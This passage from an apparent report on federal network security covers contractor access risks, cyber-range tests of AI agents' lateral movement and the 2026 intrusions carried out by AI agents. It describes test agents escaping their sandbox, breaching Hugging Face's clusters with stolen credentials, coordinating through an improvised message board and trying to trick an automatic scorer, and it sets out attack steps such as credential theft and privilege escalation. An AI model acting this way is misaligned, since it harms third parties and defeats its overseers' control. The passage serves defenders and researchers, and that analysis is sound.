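Government employees can abuse their access too. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who worked on its computer networks, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. Agencies also make the same mistakes as contractors. Hudson Rock found infostealer infections at the FBI and GAO as well as at defence companies, and CBP, like Opexus, was slow to close former employees' accounts.

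The available figures are not enough to show which group is riskier. Barracuda found that third parties featured in 66% of incidents, which would be alarming if they had 10% of all access but much less so if they had 80%. A fair comparison would count incidents per account among people who do similar work with similar access rights.

Closing a departing worker's accounts is usually harder when the worker is employed by a contractor. An agency knows when its own employees leave and controls their accounts. A contractor learns of its employees' departures before the agency does, but the agency may control some of their accounts, and neither may have a complete list. Until the contractor tells the agency and the agency acts, the former employee can still sign in, and so can anyone who has stolen that person's password.

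## How well AI agents cross networks in controlled tests

A former contractor's password may give an intruder access to one federal machine, but the intruder still has to find a way from there to others. Researchers test whether AI agents can do this without human help by running them on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that serve as targets.

### What a cyber range measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several ranges. In most of them, its experts simulate a network of machines and services and plant a chain of weaknesses, each of which opens the way to the next. The chains AISI describes begin just after the intruder gains access to the network, so they test movement inside it much more than the original break-in.

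AISI had earlier relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. A model might also solve a separate puzzle for every stage of an intrusion but still fail on a network, where it has to remember which stolen password works on which machine and notice when a step has failed.

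This gap showed up in an April 2025 contest in which Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, set AI teams against 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans, but the humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching its own range for AI agents.

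Researchers can run the same attack on a simulated network many times and record how far the agent gets, how often it finishes and what each run costs. If the network has no defenders, the tests show little about whether defenders would have caught the agent. Repeated runs also measure the agent's reliability only on that network.

### Where earlier agents got stuck

For *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor built a Windows network specifically to test lateral movement. They divided the network into several parts, including one for servers, and gave agents two tasks.

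The easier task has nine steps and starts the agent with an ordinary user's rights on a workstation where an administrator is still logged in. The agent must obtain the administrator's credential, use it to reach another machine, read a protected file and clean up afterwards. The harder task has ten steps and starts on a jump server. The agent must reach a workstation, recover a password from an administrator's locked archive and then find a folder on the domain controller that it can write to. It can use that folder to act as a domain administrator and open a restricted file. CISA's red team also went from a jump server to the domain controller in the SILENTSHIELD exercise, though by a different method.

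One copy of the model planned and chose the commands, while another judged from the results whether each step had worked. The agents completed more steps when a human expert wrote the plan than when they wrote their own, but they failed often either way. Many failures came from badly formed commands, mishandled credentials, or agents losing track of what they had done. Others came from the unstable test network, so they are weaker evidence of the agents' abilities.

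MHBench, an earlier set of tests that also covers attacks on several machines, spares agents some of these problems. The agent chooses an action, and other software turns that choice into commands. Mamun and colleagues object that this hides the mistakes that would stop an agent working alone. This is a good reason to leave out such software when measuring the model itself. But real attackers can give their agents the same kind of help, so a test that includes it may be a better guide to what those attackers could do.

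*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used the same system with six models to find out why agents get stuck. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, and other models have since overtaken all of them. The study selected the run in which each model got furthest. Even in these runs, no agent following the expert's plan reached the last three steps of the harder task. The first of those steps was to open the restricted file, so no agent got to use a domain administrator's powers. The agents struggled mostly with steps that involved credentials and moving between machines.

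Five AI models then read the record of each run and judged the main cause of trouble. When agents followed an expert's plan for the easier task, the judges mostly cited mistakes in carrying it out, such as using the wrong tool or acting on the wrong machine. When agents worked alone, planning was the most common diagnosis in five of the seven runs with verdicts from all five judges, and it tied for first in another. In the remaining run, four of the five judges thought Claude Opus 4.5 had failed to change its approach despite evidence that it wasn't working.

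Lohrasbi and colleagues did not count switching tools or rewording a command as a real change if the agent kept the same mistaken assumption. Such retries add little to an agent's chance of success.

The agents may also have been too ready to believe that a step had worked. A separate AI judge rated the explanations for each verdict for caution, giving 0.70 out of 1 to those that declared success and 0.92 to those that declared failure. If an agent wrongly concludes it has an administrator's password, every later step that uses the password will fail for a reason the agent may not think to check. No human checked these scores or the five judges' diagnoses, and models can agree and still be wrong.

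### The first complete takeover

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure a model's work. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so AISI expected a larger budget would have improved its results.

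Mythos Preview did not at first complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version became the first model to complete both ranges, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

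A small improvement in reliability at each step can double how often a model completes all 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would succeed about 98% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

AISI's April results came from a range with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

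### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

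Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory forests, which are groups of Windows machines with their own directories and administrators. The company uses one for ordinary business, one for managing its systems and one for research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, and the machines run security software and sign or encrypt the traffic between them. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

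The models started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no credentials for it. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's built-in administrator account, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI told them the objective but not how to achieve it. It had not planted a route, so this test, unlike The Last Ones, had no fixed list of steps to count.

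AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models succeeded in every completed run. The table puts these results beside the earlier ones:

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | – |
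| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. By contrast, Lohrasbi and colleagues found that models from late 2025 often planned badly and sometimes held on to an assumption after it had failed. The comparison is indirect because nobody has reported running the Astra models on the Canadian network, but a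 model with the older agents' weaknesses would have had little chance of solving Zero Energy 12 times in a row.

### The conditions behind the result

A mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over the machines on the outside of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this position as "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login credentials.

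The runs therefore show what the models can do once they can reach the inside of a network. They are much weaker evidence of whether the models could have crossed the barrier between the outer machines and the internal ones, because the misconfigured router let them bypass it. Real administrators also misconfigure routers, so a real attacker could start from the same position. AISI plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the mistake helped.

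AISI also turned off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to carry out cyberattacks. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards and the company's monitoring, but an agent that strayed out of a test might not have to, because testers sometimes remove safeguards to measure what a model can do.

The network's security software worked automatically, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets from theft, because it did not work well with the range's setup. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

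The lack of internet access may also have held the models back. AISI considers the scores a minimum and thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

Twelve successes in 12 runs also leaves the model's true success rate uncertain. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The bigger uncertainty is that all 23 successes by the two models came from one network, Zero Energy. More runs on it would improve the estimate of how reliably the models can solve it, but finding out how many other well-protected networks they could get through would require testing them on such networks.

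### Would a federal network be harder?

The lack of defenders is the main reason to think a real agency would be harder to attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team or that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A model that faces no penalty for setting off alarms can try whatever seems most likely to work, but on a monitored network it would have to avoid some of those methods or risk losing its access.

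But not every agency has a capable security team. The agency in SILENTSHIELD still had not caught CISA's red team after five months, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. For an agency like that, a range without defenders may be more realistic than it sounds.

AISI's fixed goal also helped the models, because they knew exactly which account they needed. A real intruder may have to search for valuable data without knowing where it is or whether it exists. The advantage was probably modest, because control of the domain controller is useful on almost any Windows network, so an agent could aim for it before deciding what to steal.

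Zero Energy was cleaner than most real networks, with no real users and no clutter from old systems, such as the forgotten password files that helped CISA's team. The Astra models had to do original security research to get through it, but they might only have needed to read a password file at an agency like the one in SILENTSHIELD.

A large, untidy network could also slow an agent down. If there are tens of thousands of machines to examine and hundreds of old passwords that no longer work, an agent that loses track of what it has tried could waste most of its budget. The weaker models of late 2025 would probably have struggled. The Astra models seem better able to cope, and checking another file or password takes little effort. On balance, clutter probably helps a capable agent, because one working lead can make up for many useless ones.

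Haigh similarly said that Zero Energy might be more secure than many live networks, and that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of UK company networks by themselves. He based this partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He did not estimate the share, and the range results alone are not enough to estimate it.

Zero Energy also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas federal agencies make heavy use of commercial clouds. In a separate AISI experiment on a cloud system, one model found a mistake in the settings that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without any action by those users. The route had five steps, and finding it cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A single example can't show how common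 such routes are, but it suggests that models can find them in clouds as well as in Windows networks.

For now, attackers who want a model as strong as the Astra models have to use one that a company controls and monitors. Haigh expects that open-weight models of similar ability, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, will probably become available in 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones. The company that made such a model could not switch off an attacker's copy or see what the attacker was doing with it. Haigh advises organisations to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

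An agency could get a more direct answer by building a range that resembles part of its own network. The range would need to include the old servers, forgotten accounts and badly placed passwords that Zero Energy lacks, and the agency's usual security staff should monitor it as they would the real network. It would also have to be completely disconnected from the agency's live systems, or the test could cause the kind of accident that Bob Costello warned about.

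## Autonomous intrusions into real networks in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Soon afterwards, Bob Costello warned that an AI agent testing an agency's defences might similarly move into a system outside the test. In most of the year's other well-documented intrusions, a person chose the target and left much of the work to agents.

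### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's clusters

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the models' usual safeguards. An unreleased research model trained by OpenAI to be persistent carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. Agents in several runs then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report.

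The agents had no direct network path into Hugging Face's clusters, so they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login requirement. They used it as a staging point to send commands and move stolen files. Modal said its own platform had not been affected. The agents also collected credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, which let them upload datasets as those users.

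Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets using programs called workers. Workers run in clusters, groups of machines that administrators manage as one. The table combines times from OpenAI's report with those in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What made it possible |
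|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents found 14 working user credentials. | The credentials were in a public dataset. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production worker returned its own stored secrets. | The worker checked remote addresses in a dataset but not local file locations. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents ran their first command on a worker. | A second flaw let a dataset carry instructions. |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents controlled the machine beneath a worker. | The worker could read the machine's own credentials. |
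| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over clusters. | An old configuration error had given a shared account unrestricted rights. |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The staging machine joined Hugging Face's private network. | A key to that network was among the stolen secrets. |

The most damaging credential was the one used at 22:43 on 11 July, which belonged to a shared tool for managing access to the clusters. An intruder could reach it in only a few steps from a worker that opens strangers' files. The old records server in the contractor example had the same weakness.

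OpenAI says the agents went from their first command on a single worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, most of them on a Saturday night. The agents could reach 181 devices from the private network, according to noze. They also got into Hugging Face's source code and staff messaging system before the security team cut off their access on 13 July.

### Thousands of attempts and hundreds of agents

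Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages nearly three a minute. The agents were busiest on 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute.

Hugging Face said that the agents' failed paths vastly outnumbered their successful ones, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test* cautions that nobody can calculate an exact failure rate from the published figures. An action could be as minor as listing some files, so the 17,600 actions can't each be counted as an attempt to break in.

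The agents also shared what they found. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an improvised message board, and 700 of these agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent designed the dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return files, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same method.

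A variation on the earlier arithmetic shows how much agents can gain by sharing discoveries. Suppose 20 agents each get one try at each of five steps, and each try has a 10% chance of success. If they work separately, the chance that at least one agent completes all five steps is about 0.02%. If they share what they find, the group gets 20 tries at each step, and its chance of completing all five is 52%. This assumes that the tries are independent and that a discovery works for every agent, as a stolen password often does.

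Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by finding the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. On either account, the agents targeted Hugging Face because of what they thought it stored. Agents could target a government agency for the same reason if it holds data connected with a test.

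Hugging Face discovered the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also set stricter limits on what could run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even at weekends. According to noze, the company stopped workers from reading their machines' credentials. OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted its test systems' connections to the internet and expanded its monitoring of agents.

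Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An agency could face the same problem during an incident, so it would need to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

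### How much did the agents control?

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the agents' control of the clusters differently. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged program running in another. It describes the administrator access as a read-only view of the cluster's contents. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, the shared credential gave full administrator rights over several internal clusters, and the agents had spread to eleven machines. HiddenLayer, a security company, also describes administrator access to multiple clusters.

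OpenAI's report is not entirely consistent on this point, since its 13-hour figure refers to access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters". The two companies may be measuring different things, as OpenAI could read what its agents had done, while Hugging Face could check what the stolen credential allowed. If the credential opened several clusters but the agents made full use of only one, both accounts could be right. The larger number of clusters matters more to the company cleaning up, which has to check everything the intruder could have changed.

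The accounts also differ on the source code. OpenAI says an agent changed a private code repository and submitted a draft change, which set off automatic checks, but that nobody merged it into the product. According to noze, Hugging Face's review confirmed that the agents had been able to alter code but found no unauthorised changes. The review may have considered only what was left after the draft was closed and deleted.

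Hugging Face and OpenAI agree that the agents took material connected with the test. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets of this kind. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the private network.

Both companies have reputations to protect, so neither account is neutral. METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved, not what happened on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its key findings, but an independent examination of Hugging Face's records would best settle how far the agents got.

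### The campaign against Taiwan's government

A few days before the Hugging Face intrusion, somebody used AI agents to attack government systems in Asia. Dream, an Israeli security company, learned of it from an online archive of 1,395 files that the operation had produced. Dream did not name the country, but Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that a person with knowledge of the incident had told the Financial Times it was Taiwan.

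The campaign lasted four days and used up to eight agents at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operators built their tool from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs for running AI agents, neither designed for hacking.

The agents began with the government's shared sign-on service, which lets people use one login for many applications. Such services publish some technical details so that applications can connect to them. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* explains that the agents used those details to find the 21 systems behind the service. They also followed a link to a public site with the national guide for connecting to the service. Much of the discovery stage therefore needed no stolen password.

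The tool ranked possible routes and changed the ranking as results came in. When a method failed, it assigned another agent to search the internet for an alternative. The Canadian researchers who studied models from late 2025 found that agents repeated small variations on a mistaken idea, so the tool's ability to change course is an important difference. That ability may come as much from the operators' design as from the underlying model, which Dream could not identify.

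How far the intruders spread beyond the first systems is less certain. SecurityBrief Asia reports that they moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, and reached government technology suppliers. But CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream saying the operation was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. A company that was scanned was not necessarily breached, so the number of energy companies breached could be much lower than seven.

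Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", which is more accurate than some headlines. People chose the target and put considerable effort into adjusting the tool and coordinating its agents, but the tool could then adapt without their help. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese. Dream took this as a sign of a probable link to China but did not attribute the campaign to a government or a known group. Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment.

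### ARTEX and the FBI alert

Attackers who lack the skill to build such a tool can download one. ARTEX, the tool that Barracuda matched to its own intrusion, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for use in authorised security tests. It turns a plain-language instruction into tasks for several AI agents. Its developer removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

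The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used the ARTEX tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI considered ARTEX particularly effective against systems that organisations overlook, including legacy services and portals for partners and suppliers.

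Supplier portals and old services are among the weak points of federal networks. A supplier portal has to accept logins from people outside the agency, and nobody may be watching an old service that few people still use. The FBI therefore advised organisations to list everything they have on the internet, including peripheral systems. Many federal agencies have struggled to list even their connected devices.

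The alert's best-known example was the compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service in October. Attackers used stolen application identities, which work much like service accounts, to try to enter the Microsoft 365 environments, or tenants, of ConnectWise's customers. They attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* stresses that these were not confirmed breaches. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) also quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication".

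The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7% of the tenants targeted, though Huntress may not have found every case. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* wrongly reported that the attackers had gained access to all the targeted tenants. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China.

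Reports also disagree about how many organisations were breached by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike says used ARTEX. iAfrica reports more than 200 organisations targeted in 14 countries and at least nine compromised, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached in 11 days. The Vanguard USA may have counted targets as breaches. Criminals in South Korea also used the tool. An attack on three large banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, and police arrested seven suspects over a separate series of attacks on more than 90 organisations.

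Amazon caught ARTEX agents on decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole keys to commercial AI services and used them to search for more keys. Stolen keys weaken one of the few limits on a persistent agent, the cost of computing, because somebody else is billed. Amazon could not verify the results the agents reported elsewhere. Its caution is sensible, since earlier tests suggested that agents can too readily treat a step as successful.

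The FBI said ARTEX needs little human input and lets people with minimal technical skill run several complex attacks at once. But as in the Barracuda case, identifying the tool does not show how much a person directed the attack.

### Intrusions at government agencies

News of two more federal intrusions broke in November 2026. Hackers targeted the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to check warrants and criminal histories. Another incident affected the Agriculture Department's payments database and forced some department systems offline, according to Engadget's *FBI and USDA were reportedly targeted in back-to-back cyberattacks*. MeriTalk had dated an intrusion into the department's cloud databases to late October, so the shutdown may have been a delayed result of that break-in or part of a separate incident.

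Anonymous officials have linked both intrusions, and another at an unclassified intelligence system, to ARTEX. The FBI's alert does not make that link or name any government department as a confirmed victim, but it came out before the press reported the intrusions at the crime database and the Agriculture Department. Engadget reported that it was unclear who was responsible or whether the two incidents were related. Business Today's *FBI crime database suffers hacking incident in second major intrusion this year* adds that neither the extent of the FBI compromise nor the theft of sensitive data had been confirmed.

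The officials may have seen evidence that is not public, but for now the link is only a lead. The FBI could support it by publishing the kind of traces that Barracuda described, though these would identify the tool and not the attacker. Hackers can also get into federal systems without AI, and two experts thought they probably did so at Cloud One.

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

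The Medicare breach shows how much a government may depend on the company running an agent to learn of an intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, found its intruder by itself and had already begun cleaning up when OpenAI contacted it. If an agency does not notice an agent, the records that would reveal the breach may exist only at the AI company, which has to look for them and then tell the agency, a process that took about three months in Australia.

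### Is an autonomous intruder only a faster one?

Security specialists disagree about how much these cases should change how organisations defend themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was new in the operator's speed and autonomy, not in the steps it took. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* similarly argues that the agents exploited a flaw, stole credentials and reused them, as human intruders do, and that long-established defences still work.

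Anthropic's data seems to support this view. All 13,873 malicious activities in one of its studies fitted categories in the ATT&CK catalogue. But Anthropic draws a different lesson, because the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack and decides when to change direction. The categories are also broad. "Credential access" covers the theft of one password or ten thousand, so a good fit with the catalogue is weak evidence of whether defenders can keep up.

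An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that defences must change if they rely on attackers giving up after a few tries. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that running many agents in parallel makes more attacks worth attempting, and that defenders working at human scale cannot keep up. They conclude that defenders need AI agents that can attack the defenders' own systems and find the weaknesses before attackers do.

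The Hugging Face case is good evidence that familiar defences still matter. Its worst moment came from an account with far too many rights, which least privilege is meant to prevent. During the same intrusion, an agent using GPT-5.6 stole a machine's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's other secrets. Those credentials covered only that machine and its program, so the system denied it access.

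Patching offered less protection because the agents found previously unknown flaws. This is a problem if "known methods" means "known flaws", but less of one for Sophos's advice to block general techniques rather than rely on a race to patch each flaw.

Hugging Face shut the agents out about 46 hours after their first command on a worker, too late to stop them from controlling clusters, which they did within 13 hours. Its security tools had produced several warnings, but nobody combined them quickly enough to see how serious the attack was, according to noze. The response was still faster than in the earlier cases, such as FEMA, where the hacker stayed for about six weeks. In the CISA exercise with the weakened file store, the human testers needed about two weeks to control a domain controller, so a response within 46 hours would have stopped them well before that. This comparison is rough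 because the networks were very different and CISA's testers were partly trying to stay hidden.

At least one failure, however, came from misjudgment rather than a lack of time. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop the test.

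A second alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, fits the argument about speed better. It concerned other agents active in OpenAI's own network. By 14:43 agents had obtained credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That would be a quick response to many human intruders, who often pause to study what they have found.

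The number of attempts is harder to judge. An ordinary script can also try stolen credentials on thousands of accounts, so ConnectWise is a less clear example than it looks. Self-spreading software is also old. The security writer Bruce Schneier compared the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of its author's control in 1988. The agents at Hugging Face and in the Taiwan campaign looked for another method when one failed, whereas a worm repeats the methods its author gave it, and defenders can stop it everywhere by blocking them.

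Anzenna's distinction between two kinds of control accounts for much of the disagreement. At Hugging Face, the controls that put something out of the agents' reach held, while those that depended on somebody noticing failed. For example, the dataset software fetched remote data only from approved addresses, which blocked the agents' first approach, but they then found that it did not check local files. Each failed attempt took the agents very little effort but gave Hugging Face's staff one more faint signal to examine among thousands.

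Removing an account's unnecessary rights protects against both slow humans and fast agents, provided no other route remains. Reviewing alerts on Monday morning, however, is much less useful against an agent that starts on Saturday. The agency in SILENTSHIELD had more basic problems, since it failed to catch human testers in five months. An agent's speed matters most to agencies that already respond within a day or two, because that may no longer be fast enough.

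## How segmentation limits movement, and where it fails

If a firewall blocks every connection between two machines, an intruder on one cannot move directly to the other, however fast or persistent it is. The main weakness of segmentation is that people need some connections to do their work, and an intruder can use those too.

### Ways of separating machines

The simplest method is to sort machines into a few large zones, such as one for laptops, one for internal servers and one for public websites, and put firewalls between them. An intruder on a public web server cannot connect to the payroll server unless a rule allows it. Zones are fairly cheap because most agencies already own the equipment and need only a small number of rules. But machines within a zone can usually connect to each other, so an intruder who gets into the server zone can try to break into every other server there.

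Firewalls also need a rule for connections that nobody has considered. A default-deny rule blocks every connection that is not on a list. If a technician plugs in an old server and forgets about it, the server cannot communicate across the firewall until somebody adds it to the list. With a default-allow rule, an intruder could use the server straight away. Default deny requires administrators to know every connection the organisation needs, because any they leave out will stop working.

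Microsegmentation draws boundaries around single machines or applications, so a web server might be able to reach its own database but not the one beside it. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a planning guide mainly for civilian agencies, compares several ways to do this. Network equipment can enforce the rules without changes to the machines, which suits old ones, but it gives administrators less information about the user or program behind a connection. Software on each machine gives them more information and keeps working when an employee takes a laptop home, but someone has to install and maintain it on every machine, and many old or specialised devices cannot run it. Clouds have built-in controls, but these may not work with another provider.

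In a zero-trust design, the rules also depend on who is requesting access. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) set out this model in 2020, and CISA's guide explains how it handles a request. When an employee tries to open an application, an enforcement point in front of it sends the details to a decision point, which compares them with the agency's policy and may also check the condition of the laptop or recent warnings about attacks. The enforcement point then allows or refuses the connection, and the system can repeat the check while the connection lasts. An employee might get less access from an unknown device abroad at midnight than from an office laptop at noon. However, an intruder using that office laptop and a stolen login could still pass the check.

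Administrators need access to almost everything, so many organisations have them manage servers from dedicated computers without email or web browsing. The servers accept administrative connections only from those computers, so an intruder on an administrator's ordinary laptop cannot use it to manage servers. This arrangement requires extra machines and slows administrators down, so they are tempted to take shortcuts, such as sharing a jump server in the SILENTSHIELD assessment.

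An agency can put a system it cannot patch behind a dedicated firewall or gateway. For the old records server in the contractor example, the gateway could accept connections only from the contractor's approved computer and the few applications that need the records. It could also require the second proof of identity that the server cannot check. CISA recommends limiting traffic to and from old devices, since an intruder could use one to attack other machines. The server remains unpatched, so if its flaw is in the service those applications use, an intruder who controls one of the applications can still exploit it.

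A one-way gateway lets data travel in only one direction. Some consist of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A power plant can use one to send readings to its office network, and an intruder in the office network cannot reach the plant's controls through it. Most network software expects replies, so the link needs special software at both ends. Engineers also cannot use it for remote repairs. A gateway that carries files into a secret network stops stolen data from leaving by the same path, but a malicious file can still come in.

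Full isolation, called an air gap, leaves an outside intruder with no network connection to use. Staff then have to carry data and updates across by hand, so the machines may go longer without patches. Isolation also doesn't limit how far malicious code spreads once someone has carried it in.

### A network of 1,000 machines

If each of 1,000 machines on a network can connect to the other 999, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If administrators divide the machines into 20 sealed segments of 50, each machine can connect to only 49 others, which leaves 1,000 × 49 = 49,000 connections, or about 5% of the original number.

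Now suppose the administrators add a management server that installs updates on all 1,000 machines. It has to reach every segment, so whoever controls it can reach every machine. Adding the server barely changes the number of permitted connections, as the table shows.

| Network | Permitted connections | Share of all possible connections | Other machines within reach of an ordinary machine | Other machines within reach of the management server |
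|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 999,000 | 100% | 999 | – |
| 20 sealed segments | 49,000 | 4.9% | 49 | – |
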